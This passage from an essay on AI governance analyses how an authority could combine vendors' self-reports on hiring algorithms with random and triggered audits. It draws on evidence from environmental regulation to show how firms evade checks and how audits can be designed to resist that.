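But each false report has only a 5% chance of being in the sample. About 95 of the 100 dishonest vendors will not be caught that year, and the penalty would have to exceed $4 million to make a false report that gains a vendor $200,000 unprofitable.

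The difference grows with the number of reports. If there were 100,000 reports and a tenth were false, 50 random checks would still have about a 99.5% chance of finding at least one false report. But each false report would have only a 0.05% chance of being checked, so the penalty would have to exceed $400 million to deter it. A small random sample is therefore useful for finding out whether dishonesty is common, but does little to deter a particular vendor.

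Even for measuring the share of false reports, 50 checks give only a rough estimate. If five of them turn up false reports, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. If none do, as many as 6% of all reports could still be false, by the same 3/n rule that applies to the triage test.

The authority would need to make 200 checks a year to give every report a 20% chance of being checked. If each check took an auditor two days, two full-time auditors could do them all. Certifying all 1,000 systems at 20 days each would take 100 auditors. The two-day figure is invented. It is plausible for recomputing a ratio from records the vendor has kept, but it would be far too low for the triage model.

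### What happened with pollution reports

Environmental regulators have relied on self-reports for decades. According to Shimshack and Ward (2002), American regulators enforce limits on conventional water pollutants largely by using emissions figures that firms report themselves. Inspectors visit often to verify the figures but rarely impose fines.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has also tried leniency for firms that report their own violations, much as Kaplow and Shavell's model suggests. Since 1995, its Audit Policy has reduced or waived penalties for a facility that promptly discloses a violation, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities used it between 1997 and 2003.

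Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that regulators shifted enforcement away from firms that disclosed violations, and that these firms then improved their compliance and environmental performance. Toffel and Short concluded that the lighter treatment seemed justified.

Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), a draft of the same study, compared 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with about 19,300 that hadn't but were in the same industry and had the same recent record of inspections, violations and enforcement. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, and 17% fewer inspections than the comparison group.

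The average combines facilities with different compliance records. Among facilities with clean records, those that disclosed had 23% fewer releases than those that didn't. Among facilities with recent violations, the reduction was 7%, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two groups was only borderline significant, so a poor record may matter less than these figures suggest. Still, it would be risky to reduce checks on a vendor with a history of false reports just because it has disclosed a problem.

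The study has other limits. Facilities chose whether to disclose, and those that did may have been planning to improve anyway. The release figures came from the facilities' own reports to a national inventory, so some of the apparent improvement could come from changes in reporting. The figures could also understate the improvement, because a facility that monitors itself more carefully may notice and report releases it would previously have missed.

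Evidence conflicts on whether inspections and enforcement make firms more likely to disclose violations. Toffel and Short's 2007 draft cites studies in which facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced an inspection or prosecution, or were in a heavily inspected industry. *Corporate self policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that used the Audit Policy with 551 whose violations came to light in other ways, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. But the second group is an odd baseline for judging the effect of inspections, because it leaves out ordinary firms that kept quiet and weren't caught.

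The same comparison found that companies were likely to use the policy to disclose violations of reporting rules, but not more serious emissions or permit violations. If inspectors reward any admission with fewer visits, a vendor could admit to a missing form and still hide the warehouse jobs.

### Self-audits find less

*Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) reports a small experiment in which firms were randomly assigned to either an on-site audit by Norway's environmental agency or a self-audit. The on-site audits found more violations. Because the assignment was random, the self-audited firms should not have had fewer violations to begin with, and Telle concludes that they were hiding some.

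The experiment also tested whether a higher chance of an audit would deter firms, as the formula predicts. Announcing more frequent audits had no effect on compliance, but firms that were actually audited complied much better afterwards. Telle attributes the lack of effect to the agency's heavy use of warnings. If a first violation brings only a warning, the penalty in the formula is close to zero, so doubling the chance of detection barely raises the expected penalty. A firm that has already been warned has more to lose from another violation. An authority that plans to warn hiring vendors before fining them can therefore expect many to put off complying until they are warned.

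### Predictable checks and missing records

Polluters, too, may behave well only when someone is measuring. The EPA publishes a calendar of when many of its air monitors will run, often one day in six. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare air quality on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution around these monitors was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was over 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit and so had more to lose. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day. On monitored days, cities were also 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to pollute less.

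The gap was small on average, perhaps because many factories and drivers would have to change their behaviour at once. A software vendor could find it much easier to switch to a fairer version of its model for the week of an announced test.

Monitors can also collect less data when the results are likely to be bad. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found that one monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. For the hiring model, the equivalent would be a month of application records that the vendor says it has lost. If the authority skips such months, vendors have a reason to lose records, so it should treat a missing record as a failed check unless the vendor has a convincing explanation.

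Outside monitors can still gain business from those they check. In China, a reform moved control of air-monitoring stations from local governments to outside firms that the central government chose. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that local governments then bought significantly more from the firms assigned to them. Assigning checkers to vendors of hiring systems, as the Gujarat experiment did with plants, would therefore work better if the checkers were banned from selling those vendors anything else.

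### Which systems should get the checks?

Regulators can combine self-reports with outside checks in several ways, which differ mainly in who or what triggers a closer look.

| Design | What it needs | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers by stakes | A clear rule for sorting systems, and someone who checks the sorting | Describe a high-risk system as a minor one |
| Random checks | A complete list of systems, preserved records and little notice | Stay off the list, lose records or prepare for the visit |
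| Reviews after incidents or updates | A duty to report both, and a way for the public to complain | Call an incident a glitch, or split a large update into small ones |
| Access for outside researchers | Usable data or test accounts, and protection from lawsuits | Supply a special version, or restrict what researchers may test |
| Liability for false statements | Specific, signed claims and someone able to disprove them | Write vaguely, or sell through a company with few assets |

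Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before using an automated decision system, and to publish the result. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Score | Likely effects of its decisions | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or no impact; brief and reversible | No peer review; the system may decide alone |
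| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | Peer review; the system may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | Peer review; a person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent and irreversible | As for level III, with stricter peer review |

These levels put the most scrutiny where mistakes are hardest to undo. But the department completes the questionnaire itself, so whether it gets an outside review depends on a self-report. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards also gets a 15% reduction in its score. A system that scored 55% would then drop from level III to level II, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. The reduction may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but overly optimistic answers would also earn it. Publishing the answers at least lets outsiders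 challenge them.

If an authority allocates checks by risk tier, developers have even more reason to under-declare their systems' risk. Suppose it assigns 40 of its 50 checks to 100 high-stakes systems and the other ten to the remaining 900. A false report on a high-stakes system then has a 40% chance of being checked, and a penalty just above $500,000 is enough to make a lie worth $200,000 unprofitable. In the lower tier, the chance is about 1%, and the penalty for the same lie has to exceed $18 million. A vendor that wants to avoid scrutiny could describe its hiring model as a tool for "organising applications" and reduce its chance of a check by a factor of 36.

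The solution is to check the declared tier separately. This is much quicker than checking a ratio, because an official can usually tell from a product's manual and a customer's contract whether the product ranks job applicants. Officials could check 180 of the 900 lower-tier systems this way, giving each a 20% chance of being checked.

### Surprise visits, complaints and updates

Random checks work best if the vendor can't prepare for them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 205 English hospitals where patients rated cleanliness higher during inspection periods. It also cites evidence that unannounced visits to nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care, while announced visits could be better at revealing organisational problems. For the hiring model, an authority could ask for last March's application file without notice but arrange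 interviews with the vendor's staff in advance.

An authority can use complaints to direct its checks to where something has already gone wrong. Raji and colleagues report that complaints about American nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections, and they suggest a national system for reporting incidents that involve algorithms. But they also cite evidence that people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods complain less about the condition of their streets. New York's experience suggests that rejected applicants also rarely complain. An authority that waited for complaints would therefore mostly check systems whose users are confident and well informed.

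Data from a second source may work better than complaints. Raji and colleagues note that people pay their taxes much more reliably when employers and banks also report their income. The supermarket chain has its own records of whom it interviewed, so an authority could collect the ratio from both the chain and the vendor and investigate when the figures differ. This would fail if the two companies agreed on a false figure, which they might do because a low ratio could embarrass both.

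Reviews after updates need a definition of an update that vendors can't easily avoid. If only changes above a certain size trigger a review, a vendor can split a large change into ten smaller ones. The authority could instead measure the total change since the last review, for example by running the current model on a fixed set of old applications and counting how many decisions differ from those of the reviewed version. Software can easily do this for every version. The count could miss a serious fault that affects only a few applicants, so the authority should also require a new ratio for each kind of job.

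### Researchers and courts

Outside researchers add checks that the authority doesn't have to pay for, and they may think of questions that neither it nor the vendor has considered. But companies sometimes threaten these researchers. Raji and colleagues report that New York University researchers studying how Facebook targets advertisements received a cease-and-desist demand. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours only for researchers who follow established good practice, so that calling something research wouldn't excuse careless handling of private data.

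A company can also permit an audit that is too narrow to be useful. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, volunteered for an outside audit. According to Raji and colleagues, the audit reviewed the documentation for only one of its assessments and didn't independently evaluate its data or models. Readers of the report had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. A vendor that knows which account belongs to a researcher can also give that account a better version of its product, as Volkswagen's cars ran more cleanly in official tests than on the road. Researchers can reduce this risk by working through an ordinary customer such as the supermarket chain.

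Liability strengthens all the other checks, because vendors caught misreporting have to pay. It can also make detection more likely, since a rejected applicant's lawyer may be able to make the vendor hand over records in court. But punishing every wrong number severely would encourage vendors to publish as few numbers as possible, and would also harm some innocent vendors. If checkers wrongly reject 2% of honest reports, the 50 random checks will produce about one false accusation for every five or six correct ones. The authority should therefore have a second checker confirm each finding, and reserve the largest penalties for statements that the vendor knew were false or made no effort to verify.

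Nobody can punish a vague statement as false, so the law would also have to require specific figures and treat a missing figure as a violation in itself.

### Dividing up the fifty checks

An authority with 50 checks and 1,000 vendors might use 25 for a random sample of the 100 high-stakes systems and ten for a random sample of the other 900. It could keep the remaining 15 for complaints, incidents and suspicious updates. Each high-stakes report would then have at least a 25% chance of being checked, so a penalty above $800,000 would make the $200,000 lie unprofitable. Vendors that had filed a false report could face a check every year until they had a clean record.

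The authority should keep the results of random checks separate from those of triggered checks. It chose the triggered cases because they looked suspicious, so finding six false reports in 15 such checks doesn't mean that 40% of all reports are false. Even the random results need adjusting, because the authority checks high-stakes systems at a higher rate than others. Suppose five of the 25 high-stakes reports and one of the ten others are false. High-stakes systems make up only a tenth of the total, so the better estimate of the overall share of false reports is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 10%, or 11%. Adding up the results without this adjustment would give 6 out of 35, or 17%.

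That estimate would still be very uncertain, because nine-tenths of it depends on ten checks. The authority would move checks into the lower tier if it mainly wanted to know how honest vendors were in general, but would leave them where they were if it mainly wanted to protect the people with the most to lose.
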